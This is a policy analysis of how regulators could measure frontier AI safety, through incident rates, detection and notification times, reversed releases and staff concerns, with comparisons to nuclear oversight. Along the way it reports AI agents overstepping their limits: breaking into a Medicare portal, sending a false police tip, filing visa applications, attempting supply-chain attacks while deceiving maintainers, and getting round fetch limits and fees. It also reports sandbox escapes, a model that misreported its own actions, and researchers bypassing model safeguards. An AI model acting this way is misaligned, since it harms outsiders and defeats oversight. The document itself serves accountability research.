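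Near misses may need their own reporting channel. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides from the May workshop, separates formal incident reports to a government body from information sharing, a continuous exchange meant for learning and prevention. A company could formally report its Class 1 to 3 events and send near misses through the second channel, without being penalized for a high count. A regulator could still compare the two counts. A company with three Class 2 incidents and no near misses probably has poor monitoring, because its agents are unlikely to have succeeded every time they tried.

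### Denominators and incidents that outsiders find

Agent-hours are a reasonable denominator because they grow with use, but the numerator needs a suitable unit too. If all 1,200 agents had run throughout the three days of the Hugging Face attack, they would have worked 86,400 hours. Counting the attack as one incident gives a rate of 0.012 per 1,000 agent-hours, while counting each of the 700 participating agents gives 8.1. The first figure doesn't show that many agents acted together in the failure, and the second makes one failure look like hundreds of independent ones. A company should therefore report the number of incidents and, for each serious one, how many agents took part.

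Incidents per agent-hour can rise simply because models get faster. If a new agent does three times as much in an hour, it will have three times as many incidents per hour even if each action is as safe as before. Counting incidents per task avoids this, but tasks are getting longer, which can raise that rate too. The simplest remedy is for developers to report incidents, agent-hours and tasks as separate figures, so the regulator can calculate both rates. Incidents from tests designed to provoke misbehavior should also be reported separately, since otherwise a company that doubled such testing would look worse.

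None of these denominators corrects for weak monitoring. The federal practices call for developers to attack their own monitors, using both people and AI systems. These tests would give an estimate of the share of incidents the monitors catch, which could be used to correct the count. Incidents that outsiders find provide another estimate of that share that doesn't depend on the company's own tests.

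If outsiders independently discover ten incidents at each of the two firms with 100 true incidents, the firm with weak monitoring will, on average, already have found three of those ten, and the firm with strong monitoring nine. The same correction as with planted violations then gives the true total of 100 for both firms. Ecologists use this method to estimate the size of an animal population from two separate catches.

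With only ten cases, the estimate is rough. Three out of ten is compatible with a detection rate between about 7% and 65%, so the first firm's true total could be anywhere from about 46 to 450. The events that reach outsiders also tend to be large, and the company is more likely to have noticed those too, which would make its monitoring look better than it is. The method hardly works for models with released weights, because the developer can't observe what other people's copies do. For this reason, Matias and Zhang want reporting duties to extend to the businesses that deploy such models.

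A quarterly report can separate incidents that the company found first from those that outsiders, such as a victim, a researcher or a government, found first. The Hugging Face breach would belong to the second group. If a company reports few incidents and outsiders found most of them first, a regulator would have good reason to examine the company's monitoring before trusting its total.

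## Security breaches and unauthorized agent actions

A developer with weak monitoring can miss an intruder copying its model weights, or one of its own agents breaking into somebody else's systems. Hoefer classes the first as a conventional cyber incident, in which a computer system is the target, and the second as a control incident, in which the AI system is the source. Companies in other industries have long experience of counting conventional cyber incidents.

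### Security figures that other industries already report

A rule that the Securities and Exchange Commission adopted in 2023 gave listed US companies four business days to disclose a cyberattack once they had judged it important to investors. Anthropic filed for a stock-market listing in October 2026, so it would take on a similar duty once its shares trade. But the rule might not cover an intruder who spent a week reading a company's safety tests, since investors might lose no money. An AI regulator would therefore need its own definition of a reportable breach, such as any confirmed unauthorized access to systems that store, train or test a frontier model. Most quarterly returns would then probably list zero or one breach, which is too few to show a trend.

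Unrepaired security flaws are more common than breaches. In 2019 CISA gave US federal agencies 15 days to fix a critical flaw in an internet-facing system and 30 days for one rated "high". An AI developer could adopt the same deadlines and report how many flaws are overdue. The total number of open flaws would be a worse measure because it rises when a company searches harder, and AI models have made searching easier. A company with 60 open flaws, three of them overdue, is probably managing better than one with 12, all overdue.

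In a penetration test, a company hires outsiders to attack its systems as a criminal would. The payment card industry's security standard requires a test at least once a year, and EU law requires some large financial firms to undergo a more realistic version every three years. AI developers could report their results to a regulator, but the number of weaknesses found depends on the testers' skill, their time and the systems they may attack. To make results comparable, the regulator could set the same task for every company's testers, such as stealing a dummy file stored alongside the model weights. Each company would report whether the testers obtained the file within a fixed time and whether staff noticed the attack.

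A developer could report how many people and automated accounts can copy the complete weights of its best model. The count would have to include everyone who uses a shared account, since otherwise a company could lower the number by making staff share passwords. Auditors in many industries already check who holds privileged accounts, although access to model weights has no exact equivalent elsewhere.

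| Figure | Routine in other industries? | Could a developer file it tomorrow? | Comparable between companies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed intrusions | Yes, if important to investors | Yes | Partly; it depends on detection |
| Overdue serious vulnerabilities | Yes, in US federal agencies | Yes | Yes, with common deadlines and severity ratings |
| People and accounts able to copy the weights | Auditors check access, but a published count is unusual | Yes | Partly; it depends on the company's size |
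| Penetration test results | Yes, in card payments and finance | Yes, with the scope and repair times | Only with a common task |

These figures measure how well a company keeps intruders out. They would not have changed when Anthropic's agent filed visa applications, because nobody had broken into Anthropic.

### How often agents exceeded their scope in tests

AISI's *Incident Report* gives one of the few published rates with a clear numerator and denominator. In July 2026 AISI ran a hacking exercise 122 times, using seven models and two simulated networks. In 10 of the runs (8%, with a 95% interval of about 4.5% to 14%), agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organizations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and to deceive its maintainers. A maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting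 real-world harm.

The 8% is an average across models with very different rates. Anthropic's Mythos 5 exceeded its scope in 9 of 43 runs (21%), GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35 (3%), and the other five models in none of their 44 combined runs. If AISI had run Mythos 5 more often, the average would have been higher. The interval is also too narrow because it assumes that the runs were independent, when in fact one agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used.

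AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. OpenAI notes that the prompt listed the networks the agents were allowed to attack and several systems they weren't, but did not explain how they could use the internet. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also made the task seem impossible within the agent's permitted scope. These conditions probably raised the rate, though AISI saw similar behavior in some runs where the agent had the instructions it needed.

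In September AISI reported on its tests of a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra, which were fully simulated and again run without OpenAI's filters. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), Astra completed an unrequested attack on out-of-scope targets in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol.

OpenAI's own test ranked the two models in the opposite order. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, from the security company Socket, quotes OpenAI's finding that Sol went beyond its authorized target 48% of the time and Astra 0%. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) gives a fourth figure, for how often Sol tried to cheat in AISI's cyber tests.

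| Test | What counted | GPT-5.6 Sol | Another model |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI exercise, July | Any unsanctioned action against real outsiders | 3% | Mythos 5: 21% |
| AISI simulation, reported in September | A completed attack on out-of-scope targets | 6.3% | Astra: 29.2% |
| AISI cyber tests, reported in July | An attempted out-of-scope or prohibited action | 12.6% | Mythos Preview: 7.8% |
| OpenAI's scope test | Going beyond the authorized target | 48% | Astra: 0% |

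Sol's rate ranges from 3% to 48%, depending on the test. The reversal between Astra and Sol may occur because completing an attack requires skill as well as a tendency to overstep. A more capable model could overstep less often and still complete more attacks. A regulator should ask developers to report attempts and completed actions separately.

The Claude Opus 5.5 system card reports a 1.5% rate of attempted sandbox escapes, but its test was different from those used for Sol and Mythos 5. The rates therefore don't show that Opus 5.5 is twice as safe as Sol, which had a 3% rate, or 14 times as safe as Mythos 5.

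### Tests, training and ordinary use

Adversarial tests give an agent a reason to take unauthorized actions and often remove some of its safeguards. The rate of misbehavior in these tests can help a regulator compare models, but it doesn't predict how often an agent will misbehave in ordinary use, such as booking a flight for a customer.

The model keeps changing during training, so a quarterly rate would average many versions, some of which no customer will ever use. The volume is also far larger. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's review of past activity covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs".

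Ordinary use affects the public most directly, but it also produces the cases that are hardest to classify. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes an Anthropic researcher who was using Mythos 5 for everyday work. The model found that a state agency's public dashboard gave every visitor an access token, and it used one to query a database without paying the usual fee. The researcher had not told it to do this, but companies might disagree about whether to record it as an unauthorized action or as resourceful research.

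Even within one company, the incident rate can vary greatly depending on which transcripts the company counts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cyber evaluations and found three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorized access to outside systems. In August, the company found a fourth case in transcripts that the first scan had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many unrelated to hacking, and found no other case as severe.

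Three in 141,000 is about 21 per million, while four in 481 million is about 0.008 per million. The rate fell by a factor of about 2,500, although Claude had behaved no better. Most of the added transcripts probably gave the model no chance to reach an outside system. The number of runs with working internet access would be a more useful denominator. Dividing by the 9.2 million transcripts that Anthropic's first-stage scan flagged for signs of such access would give about 0.4 per million, but some of those signs may have been false.

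Developers should report separate rates for adversarial tests, training and ordinary use, and a regulator should never combine them. Ranking companies would require a common test, larger than AISI's exercise, with the same tasks, permissions and written limits for every model. A tester would need about 260 independent runs of each model every quarter to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the rate from 8% to 16%.

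### Three clocks

Response times avoid some of these problems because a day is the same length at every company. Hoefer points out that a single incident can have at least three clocks. For a quarterly return, they could be:

- detection time = from the event to the company's first record of it;
- containment time = from that record until the activity has stopped and staff have blocked a repeat;
- notification time = from that record until the company tells the affected organization.

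A case in Australia shows why a regulator needs separate dates for when an incident happened, when the developer discovered it, and when the developer reported it. On June 18, 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model was researching public spending on medicines for skin conditions, according to Anews' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026). When it had difficulty getting the figures, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance system, and read non-public files. The portal held aggregate statistics, not patients' records. OpenAI discovered the break-in in August, during a review prompted by the Hugging Face breach. It emailed the responsible agency, Services Australia, on September 10, 84 days after the break-in (Tom's Hardware, *Australia says OpenAI took 84 days to email*).

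Documents tabled in Australia's parliament help split that delay into the time before and after detection. Information Age reports that the break-in happened early on June 19, Australian time, and that OpenAI's security team had documented it by August 12. By Australian dates, the delay was 83 days, with up to 54 before detection and at least 29 after. (The figure of 84 combines a US date with an Australian one.) Prime Minister Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long to inform the Government", but about two-thirds of the delay came before OpenAI had recorded the break-in. An immediate email could have shortened the delay by about a month, but avoiding the rest would have required better monitoring.

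OpenAI attributed the month-long delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later told a parliamentary inquiry that "it is better to inform, even with partial information", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). Both positions have some merit. Even after a month of checking, OpenAI's first email said it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but its public account in late September said the model had. A sensible rule would require the company to send a short early notice and correct it as the investigation continued.

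It is also unclear when the notification clock should stop. OpenAI emailed a public address for security tips, and Services Australia's staff didn't notice the message for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email. A developer can't control how quickly a government forwards an email, but it can phone officials. If companies had to report both when they sent a notice and when the recipient acknowledged it, they would have less reason to use an inbox that staff check once a day.

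### Anthropic's October disclosures

Anthropic's more recent cases follow a different pattern. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on October 9, sorts them into four categories:

1. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.
2. It submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have.
3. It worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee.
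4. It used link-shortening services to get around limits in its tool for fetching web pages.

Anthropic says the cases had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the breaches it reported in July and September. It briefed the White House and notified each government agency involved.

The false murder tip that Claude sent to the Philadelphia police was an unauthorized agent action. Claude submitted it on July 18, Anthropic discovered it on September 28, and the police learned of it on October 7, so detection took 72 days and notification took another nine. The police called the combined delay "unacceptable". They did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), so they could not have shortened the delay.

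The visa applications took far longer to find. According to PJ Media, a State Department official dated 19 of the 20 to August 2025 and the other to May 2026. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police* reports that the White House said Anthropic discovered the incidents in late September 2026. Most of the applications therefore went undetected for about 13 months. Anthropic contacted officials on October 8, at most a few weeks after the discovery.

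| Case | Detection time | Containment time | Notification time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's hacking exercise | Up to 3 days | About 1 hour | No more than 7 days |
| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | Up to 54 days | Not published | At least 29 days |
| Philadelphia police tip (Anthropic) | 72 days | No more than 11 days | 9 days |
| Visa applications (Anthropic) | About 13 months for 19 of the 20 | No more than a few weeks | No more than a few weeks |

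The seven-day figure for AISI is an upper limit because AISI notified GitHub, the website where most of the activity took place, before publishing its report. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) dates that report to August 4.

The containment figures do not all measure the same thing. AISI stopped agents that were still running, which is what most people mean by containment. Anthropic's test runs had ended long before anyone found the problem, so there was nothing left to stop. Its 11-day figure runs to October 9, when Anthropic announced that it had cut off live internet access in all its internal evaluations. If containment did not require blocking a repeat, Anthropic could have reported a time of zero, as could a company that discovered every incident a year after it ended.

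### How late discovery distorts the clocks

A company can calculate a detection time only for incidents it has found. If it has already found an incident that began within the past week, the detection time can't be more than seven days. Incidents from the same week that take longer to find will appear only in later reports, so detection times for the newest quarter will tend to look shorter than they were.

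A developer that searches carefully for old incidents looks worse, because finding them raises its average detection time. Suppose a developer finds ten incidents in a quarter, each after two days, for an average of two days. It then reviews its old transcripts and finds five more incidents, each 200 days old, and the average rises to 68 days. A competitor that never did this review would still report two days. Anthropic's visa case and OpenAI's Medicare case both came to light through this kind of review, so a regulator that penalized long detection times would discourage developers from doing it.

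Developers would reduce the distortion if they dated each incident by when it happened, as in an incident count, especially if they also listed incidents found in later reviews separately. Planted violations would give a better measure. A tester would record how long the monitors took to raise an alarm, and the company would report the median time alongside the share of planted violations the monitors caught.

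Late discovery distorts notification time much less, because the clock starts only when the company learns of the incident. Notification time is probably the easiest figure in this section to compare. The company can supply the discovery and notification dates from its records, the recipient can confirm the notification date, and the result depends little on how the company tests its models. It also resembles legal deadlines for serious incidents, most of which start at discovery. The same rule can cover confirmed intrusions and unauthorized actions. However, notification time measures how promptly a company reports a problem and provides little information about how well it prevents one.

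Companies can still influence which date the count starts from. After Anthropic's July disclosures, Rep. Casar's office asked whether anyone at the company or its evaluation partner, Irregular, had noticed unusual network traffic before July 23, and who was responsible for reviewing the logs. If a contractor saw an alert in May and a manager confirmed the breach in July, a company would prefer to count from July. The rule should count from the first alert or written report that led to the discovery, even if it came from a contractor.

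Companies also decide which cases deserve a notice. On September 16, six days after the Medicare email, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* introduced a process for disclosing unexpected model behavior. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* reports that OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12, but has set no fixed timetable for complex ones. According to Tom's Hardware, cases that affect outsiders fall into this last group, although OpenAI intends to publish an initial notice as soon as possible.

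An average notification time would leave out cases in which the developer never notifies anyone. According to NDTV's *Ignored Orders, Concealed Mistakes*, OpenAI officials knew that the company's agents had taken over a dormant German wiki in the spring but chose not to disclose it. OpenAI later said it had not considered the episode a security incident. A developer should therefore also have to report how many times its agents acted on an outsider's system without the company notifying the owner.

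## Rollbacks, withdrawals and postponed releases

A company can keep quiet about an agent that took over somebody's wiki, but customers notice when a model they use disappears. That makes reversed releases easier for a regulator to verify than most incidents. The vocabulary is loose, however. When OpenAI changed its plans for GPT-6 Astra in August 2026, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described a slower release, while OECD's *OpenAI Pauses Astra AI Model Over Autonomous Cyberattack Risks* (2026) described a pause in development. A count would have to keep five events apart:

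- *Return to an earlier version*: customers get the previous version of a model back.
- *Full withdrawal*: customers lose access to the model.
- *Removal of a feature*: the model stays, but the company takes out one function or behavior.
- *Postponed release*: the company holds a model back beyond its planned date, or cancels it.
- *Paused training or internal use*: the company stops some of its own work with a model.

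A rollback is a return to an earlier version or a full withdrawal. Rollbacks and feature removals take away something customers already had, whereas postponements and pauses can happen without any customer noticing.

### Recent cases

OpenAI's reversal of a GPT-4o update in April 2025 is the best-documented return to an earlier version. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update made the model *sycophantic*, meaning that it flattered users, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI released the update on April 24 and 25. By Sunday, April 27, staff could see that the model was misbehaving, and that night they changed its standing instructions to limit the problem. On Monday, four days after the first customers received the update, they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

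OpenAI's automated tests had looked good, and the small group of customers who tried the update liked it. None of OpenAI's pre-release tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

Anthropic suspended Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 after a government order. It had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on June 9. The government then learned that Amazon researchers had gotten past Fable 5's safeguards, and that the model had identified software vulnerabilities and, in one case, written code to exploit one. On June 12 the government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model. *Fable's Return and Fallout* attributes the order to the Department of Commerce. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5*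 (2026), the order took effect immediately and the company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day, after 19 days offline.

Anthropic disputes that the bypass was dangerous. It says that every other model it tested, including the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit. It still trained a new filter that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also causes more wrongful refusals. Anthropic has an interest in this account, but if it is right, the suspension is better evidence of the government's caution than of a failure in the company's testing.

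The closest recent example of a removed feature also involves Fable 5. On June 10, a day after the release, Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that AI researchers and developers had accused Anthropic of "secret sabotage". The feature was a set of covert limits on the model's capabilities, so walking them back may have made the model more useful without making it safer.

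OpenAI has both postponed a release and cancelled one. On August 7, 2026, it said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had critical hacking capabilities, and it slowed the release to add safety tests. Astra came out on September 3 (Axios, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). On September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had been due in October (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). In internal tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and did not always report accurately what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, also said it fell short on "staying within scope and authorisation" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

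OpenAI and Anthropic also paused some training in 2026 after their agents broke into outside systems. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). It paused training again in September after a research model reached the internet through a configuration error. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI used teams of agents to attack its own defenses during the pause, and fixed the previously unknown flaws they found before it resumed training on October 1. Anthropic says it paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. By September 1 it had resumed most of that work under new safeguards,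 according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI deactivated an unreleased model that had played a key role in the Hugging Face breach. This withdrawal fits none of the public categories, and a count of reversed releases would miss it because no customer had ever used the model.

### Leaving out commercial retirements

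Companies also retire models because newer ones are cheaper to run or sell better. The NRC has a similar problem with reactor power changes, many of which are planned. According to its technical basis, it counts a large change as unplanned only if the plant starts it less than 72 hours after discovering an abnormal condition. An AI regulator could likewise exclude any retirement that a company announced at least 60 days ahead.

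If 60 days' notice were enough to exclude a withdrawal from the count, a company with a safety problem could leave the model online for 60 days to avoid counting it. The company should also have to certify that nobody on its safety staff recommended the withdrawal, and an auditor could check the records.

Events with mixed motives are harder to classify. In March 2026 OpenAI indefinitely halted an "adult mode" for sexually explicit chats. It wanted more research on how such chats affect users, but Newser's *OpenAI Drops Plan to Release Erotic Chatbot* (2026) also described the project as another abandoned "side quest". A workable rule would count an event if safety was one of the recorded reasons. If safety had to be the only reason, most companies could avoid reporting an event by adding a commercial reason.

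### The dispute over manual scrams

A safety-related reversal usually means that testing missed a problem and that the company acted once it knew. A regulator wants companies to miss fewer problems and act sooner, but a single count of reversals cannot distinguish the two. The nuclear industry raised a similar objection soon after the NRC began using its indicators. The scram count includes manual scrams, in which control-room staff who see trouble shut the reactor down by hand. According to the NRC's *RIS 00-021* (2000), some industry representatives feared that staff would hesitate to do this if it worsened the plant's record.

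The NRC agreed to test a replacement that the industry had proposed. The replacement would count unplanned shutdowns by any method if the reactor went from critical to shut down within 15 minutes of the first step to stop the chain reaction. For six months from October 2000, volunteer plants reported data under the new definition while the NRC still assessed them under the old one.

The NRC (2002) reported that the two definitions captured the same eight scrams. Eight events were too few to show much, so its staff also reviewed all 92 scrams that the industry had reported in 2000 before the pilot. They found that the replacement would probably have missed 13 of them, or about 14%. A simple clarification would have recovered six of the 13, but the working group could not find a simple and effective clarification for the other seven.

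The replacement also failed to remove the incentive that had prompted the proposal, because a manual shutdown would still usually count. The NRC concluded that the replacement would probably increase the potential for unintended consequences, and kept the existing indicator. The industry's trade association now cites that indicator's breadth as a strength, noting that it already counts all unplanned scrams, manual and automatic (NEI 2026).

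The pilot compared two ways of counting shutdowns that had happened. Neither would have included a shutdown that somebody delayed or avoided, so the pilot did not establish whether counting manual scrams makes staff hesitate. The NRC kept its indicator because the alternative was worse, which was still a good reason.

Hesitation is also less dangerous at a reactor than at an AI company. If control-room staff wait too long, automatic equipment will usually shut the reactor down. AI companies are only beginning to build automatic stops. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI has monitoring tools that should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying model activity and pause the work if nobody resolves the alert in time. But managers still have to decide whether to withdraw a public model, and one reversal could change the company's rate dramatically because it makes only a few releases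 a year. A nuclear plant that runs for a typical year can have three scrams before its indicator leaves Green.

Those managers already have reasons to wait. OpenAI said that securing its research environments had brought "great cost and delays". Axios covered the company's August pause under the headline *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) and noted that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to go public. Days earlier, Anthropic had insisted that its safety measures were good enough for it not to slow down. The OECD's monitor lists the precautionary delay of Astra as an AI incident or hazard. A regulator that counted reversals as failures would add to the pressure to wait.

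### Reversals per ten releases

A usable measure would separate reversals from precautions taken before release:

value = safety-related reversals in the last four quarters ÷ releases in the last four quarters × 10

For each reversal, the company would report how long after release it happened and whether the problem had appeared in pre-release tests. It would list postponements and pauses separately, without a rate, because they can mean that the tests worked. Government-ordered reversals would also need their own line.

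| Case | Time from release to reversal | Had the problem appeared in tests? | Counts toward the rate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | 4 days to start, about 5 to finish | Formal tests missed it; some experts sensed something wrong | Yes |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 suspension, June 2026 | 3 days | Not published; Anthropic expected some bypasses | No; government order |
| Fable 5's hidden limits, June 2026 | About 1 day | Not applicable; Anthropic had imposed the limits | No; complaints from users |
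| GPT-6 Astra, August 2026 | None; postponed before release | Yes | No |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | None; never released | Yes | No |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's pauses, 2026 | None; internal work | Not applicable | No |

Only the GPT-4o update would count. The table covers the best-known reversals at two of the largest developers over about a year and a half, but it is not a complete list.

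The number of releases, which is the rate's denominator, is also uncertain. By May 2025 OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. If the April update was one of them, the rate was two reversals per ten releases (1 ÷ 5 × 10). But OpenAI expected the change to be subtle, so it did not announce that update in advance. California requires a transparency report only for a new or "substantially modified" model, so a regulator that used those reports to count releases might have found a reversal with no matching release. Any update that a company reverses should therefore also count as a release.

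GPT-6 raises the opposite problem, because its September launches could count as one release, three or four. OpenAI released Astra on September 3, and by the end of the month it had added appendices to Astra's system card for GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and "dots", a set of always-on agents powered by Astra. In November it rolled out a version of GPT-6.2 Sol for a single ChatGPT tab, according to MacRumors (2026). If OpenAI had reversed one of the September launches, its rate would have been 10, 3.3 or 2.5 reversals per ten releases, depending on the count, so a company could lower its rate by splitting its launches. As far as public reports show, OpenAI reversed none of them. Its September rate would therefore have been zero, even though it cancelled a model and paused training that month.

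Even with an agreed definition, the rate would be based on very few events. Suppose a company makes ten releases a year and each has a 10% chance of a safety-related reversal. It would have no reversals in about 35% of years and two or more in about 26%, even if its testing was equally good throughout. One reversal in ten releases is compatible with a true rate of about 0.03 to 4.5 per ten. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 1 to 2 per ten, a regulator would need about 200 releases before the change and 200 after it, or 40 years of data. The NRC doesn't calculate a scram rate for a reactor that has run for too few hours. For the same reason, an AI regulator should usually receive the raw counts and not calculate an annual rate.

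The count also depends on how a company repairs a model. OpenAI reduced much of the harm from GPT-4o by changing the model's instructions before it began the rollback. A company that stopped there would have no reversal to report, even though its testing had missed the same problem. To count such cases, the regulator would have to ask about any urgent safety repair to a newly released model, however the company made it.

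OECD's *OpenAI Delays Release of Open-Source AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2025) reports that when OpenAI postponed an open-weight model in July 2025, Sam Altman pointed out that a company cannot take back released weights. A developer that released only open-weight models would therefore report zero rollbacks and withdrawals every year, so it should enter "not applicable" instead.

### An inquiry instead of a score

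A regulator could learn a lot from a short written account of each reversal. The account would show whether the company needs to add a test because none covered the problem before release, or improve a test that covered the problem but missed it. If a test revealed the problem and the company released the model anyway, the regulator should ask who made that decision and why.

OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update answered most of these questions. Willison (2025), who had criticized the company's first explanation as "relatively thin", compared the longer one to a good postmortem of a service outage. OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to block a launch on qualitative evidence even when the quantitative results looked good. Other developers could learn what to change from that explanation, but not from a rate of two per ten. The public explanation for GPT-6.1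 Astra was less useful. According to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, Jain said the model had done worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, but the published report did not identify them.

There is also a case against using reversals as an indicator at all. Regulators learn of most public reversals without a quarterly return, as they did when Fable 5 went offline. Even an inquiry that presumes no fault takes up managers' time, and news of it could leak shortly before a stock-market listing. If the prospect of an inquiry delayed one urgent withdrawal by a week, the harm could easily outweigh the value of anything the regulator learned from the count.

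That argument is convincing against a score and against any threshold that triggers a penalty, but it is weaker against a confidential list of dated events, because some of the most informative events are not public when they happen. OpenAI resumed training on October 1 but did not announce this until October 23, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

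The list could also include every case in which staff formally recommended a reversal and managers kept the model in service. A company would then report the warnings it ignored, and could also show when it had acted on one within a day. This would reduce the incentive to delay a reversal, although managers might then discourage staff from putting such recommendations in writing.

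## Employee safety concerns as an indicator

Managers who discourage staff from writing down warnings can keep those warnings out of the company's reports to its regulator. Nuclear workers can bypass such managers by taking safety concerns directly to the NRC, which calls them *allegations*. NRC's *Allegation Program Annual Trends Report Calendar Year 2024* defines an allegation as an assertion of impropriety or inadequacy in a regulated activity, "the validity of which has not been established." The NRC counts allegations at every reactor site but does not give the count a color rating.

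### How the NRC handles a concern

Anyone may report a concern by phone, email or letter, or by talking to a member of the NRC's staff. The NRC (2017) encourages workers to go to their own management first, because the operator has the primary responsibility for safety. A concern that reaches the agency then goes through four steps:

1. An allegation coordinator contacts the person to confirm the details. The NRC normally sends a letter of acknowledgment within 30 days.
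2. An Allegation Review Board discusses what to do, and its chair makes the final decision.
3. The agency inspects the plant, opens an investigation or asks the operator to respond.
4. Staff close the case as substantiated or unsubstantiated and write to the person with the findings.

The NRC accepts anonymous reports, but it prefers to know the source's identity so that it can ask follow-up questions. According to UCS's *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #8*, the NRC keeps nearly all sources confidential, even within the agency. The exceptions are mostly people who have already made their allegation in public, for example in a newspaper.

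Federal law forbids nuclear employers to retaliate against workers who raise safety concerns. A worker who makes a plausible claim of retaliation can choose mediation or an investigation by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The NRC can penalize the employer, but it can't order reinstatement or back pay, so a worker who wants either must complain to the Department of Labor within 180 days.

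Retaliation against one worker can also make others afraid to raise concerns, and the NRC then loses a source of safety information. When this fear extends to a crew or a department, the agency calls it a *chilled work environment*. If the operator needs to take corrective action, the NRC typically sends it a "chilling effect letter".

Holtec, which is trying to restart the closed Palisades plant in Michigan, received such a letter in 2026. Inspectors had found that staff in the supply chain and quality assurance departments hesitated to raise concerns through every available channel for fear of retaliation. The NRC found no violations or significant safety problems at the plant, according to The National's *Palisades nuclear reactor restart continues despite work environment safety findings* (2026). Holtec had 30 days to submit a plan. Michigan Public's *Palisades submits plan to encourage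 workers to report safety concerns* (2026) reports that a team independent of both departments will interview workers in December, report in January and return in February. Site staff may not choose who is interviewed or change the findings.

### Millstone

The NRC learned how much these warnings matter from a case at Millstone, a three-reactor site in Connecticut. During refueling, the operator, Northeast Utilities, had been moving all the fuel from the oldest reactor into a storage pool sooner than its license documents allowed. George Galatis, a senior engineer, began raising the problem with his managers in 1992 and petitioned the NRC in 1995. By the spring of 1996, all three reactors were shut down.

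Millstone's workers had been bringing the NRC an unusually large number of allegations for years before Galatis complained, and a 1996 agency review found that the workplace did not tolerate dissent. That October the NRC ordered Northeast Utilities to hire an independent organization to oversee its handling of employee concerns before it could restart any reactor. One reactor returned to service in 1998 and another in 1999, but the oldest never restarted.

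The Millstone case supports counting allegations, since the high count there reflected a real problem. But the NRC already had the allegations and was slow to act, so a formal indicator would have helped only if it had led officials to investigate sooner.

### What the counts show

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) received 261 allegations about reactors, nuclear materials and suppliers in 2024, compared with 268 in 2023. Between 2020 and 2024 it substantiated about 22% of the concerns about reactors and 47% of those about materials. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Investigations Are on the Rise* (2026) reports that the agency's Office of Investigations opened 90 cases in fiscal year 2025, up 9%. Retaliation cases also increased but remained well below their pre-pandemic level.

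The NRC looks for sites where staff may be afraid to raise concerns by counting only allegations from current or former employees, contractors and anonymous sources. A site gets a closer review if its count exceeds 2.25 times the median for sites with one reactor, 3 times for those with two, or 4.5 times for those with three. The median across all reactor sites was three allegations in 2024, so the cutoffs were 6.75, 9 and 13.5. Two sites exceeded their cutoff that year, St. Lucie in Florida and Quad Cities in Illinois, each with two reactors.

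| | St. Lucie | Quad Cities |
|---|---|---|
| Allegations in 2023 | 4 | 3 |
| Allegations in 2024 | 20 | 11 |
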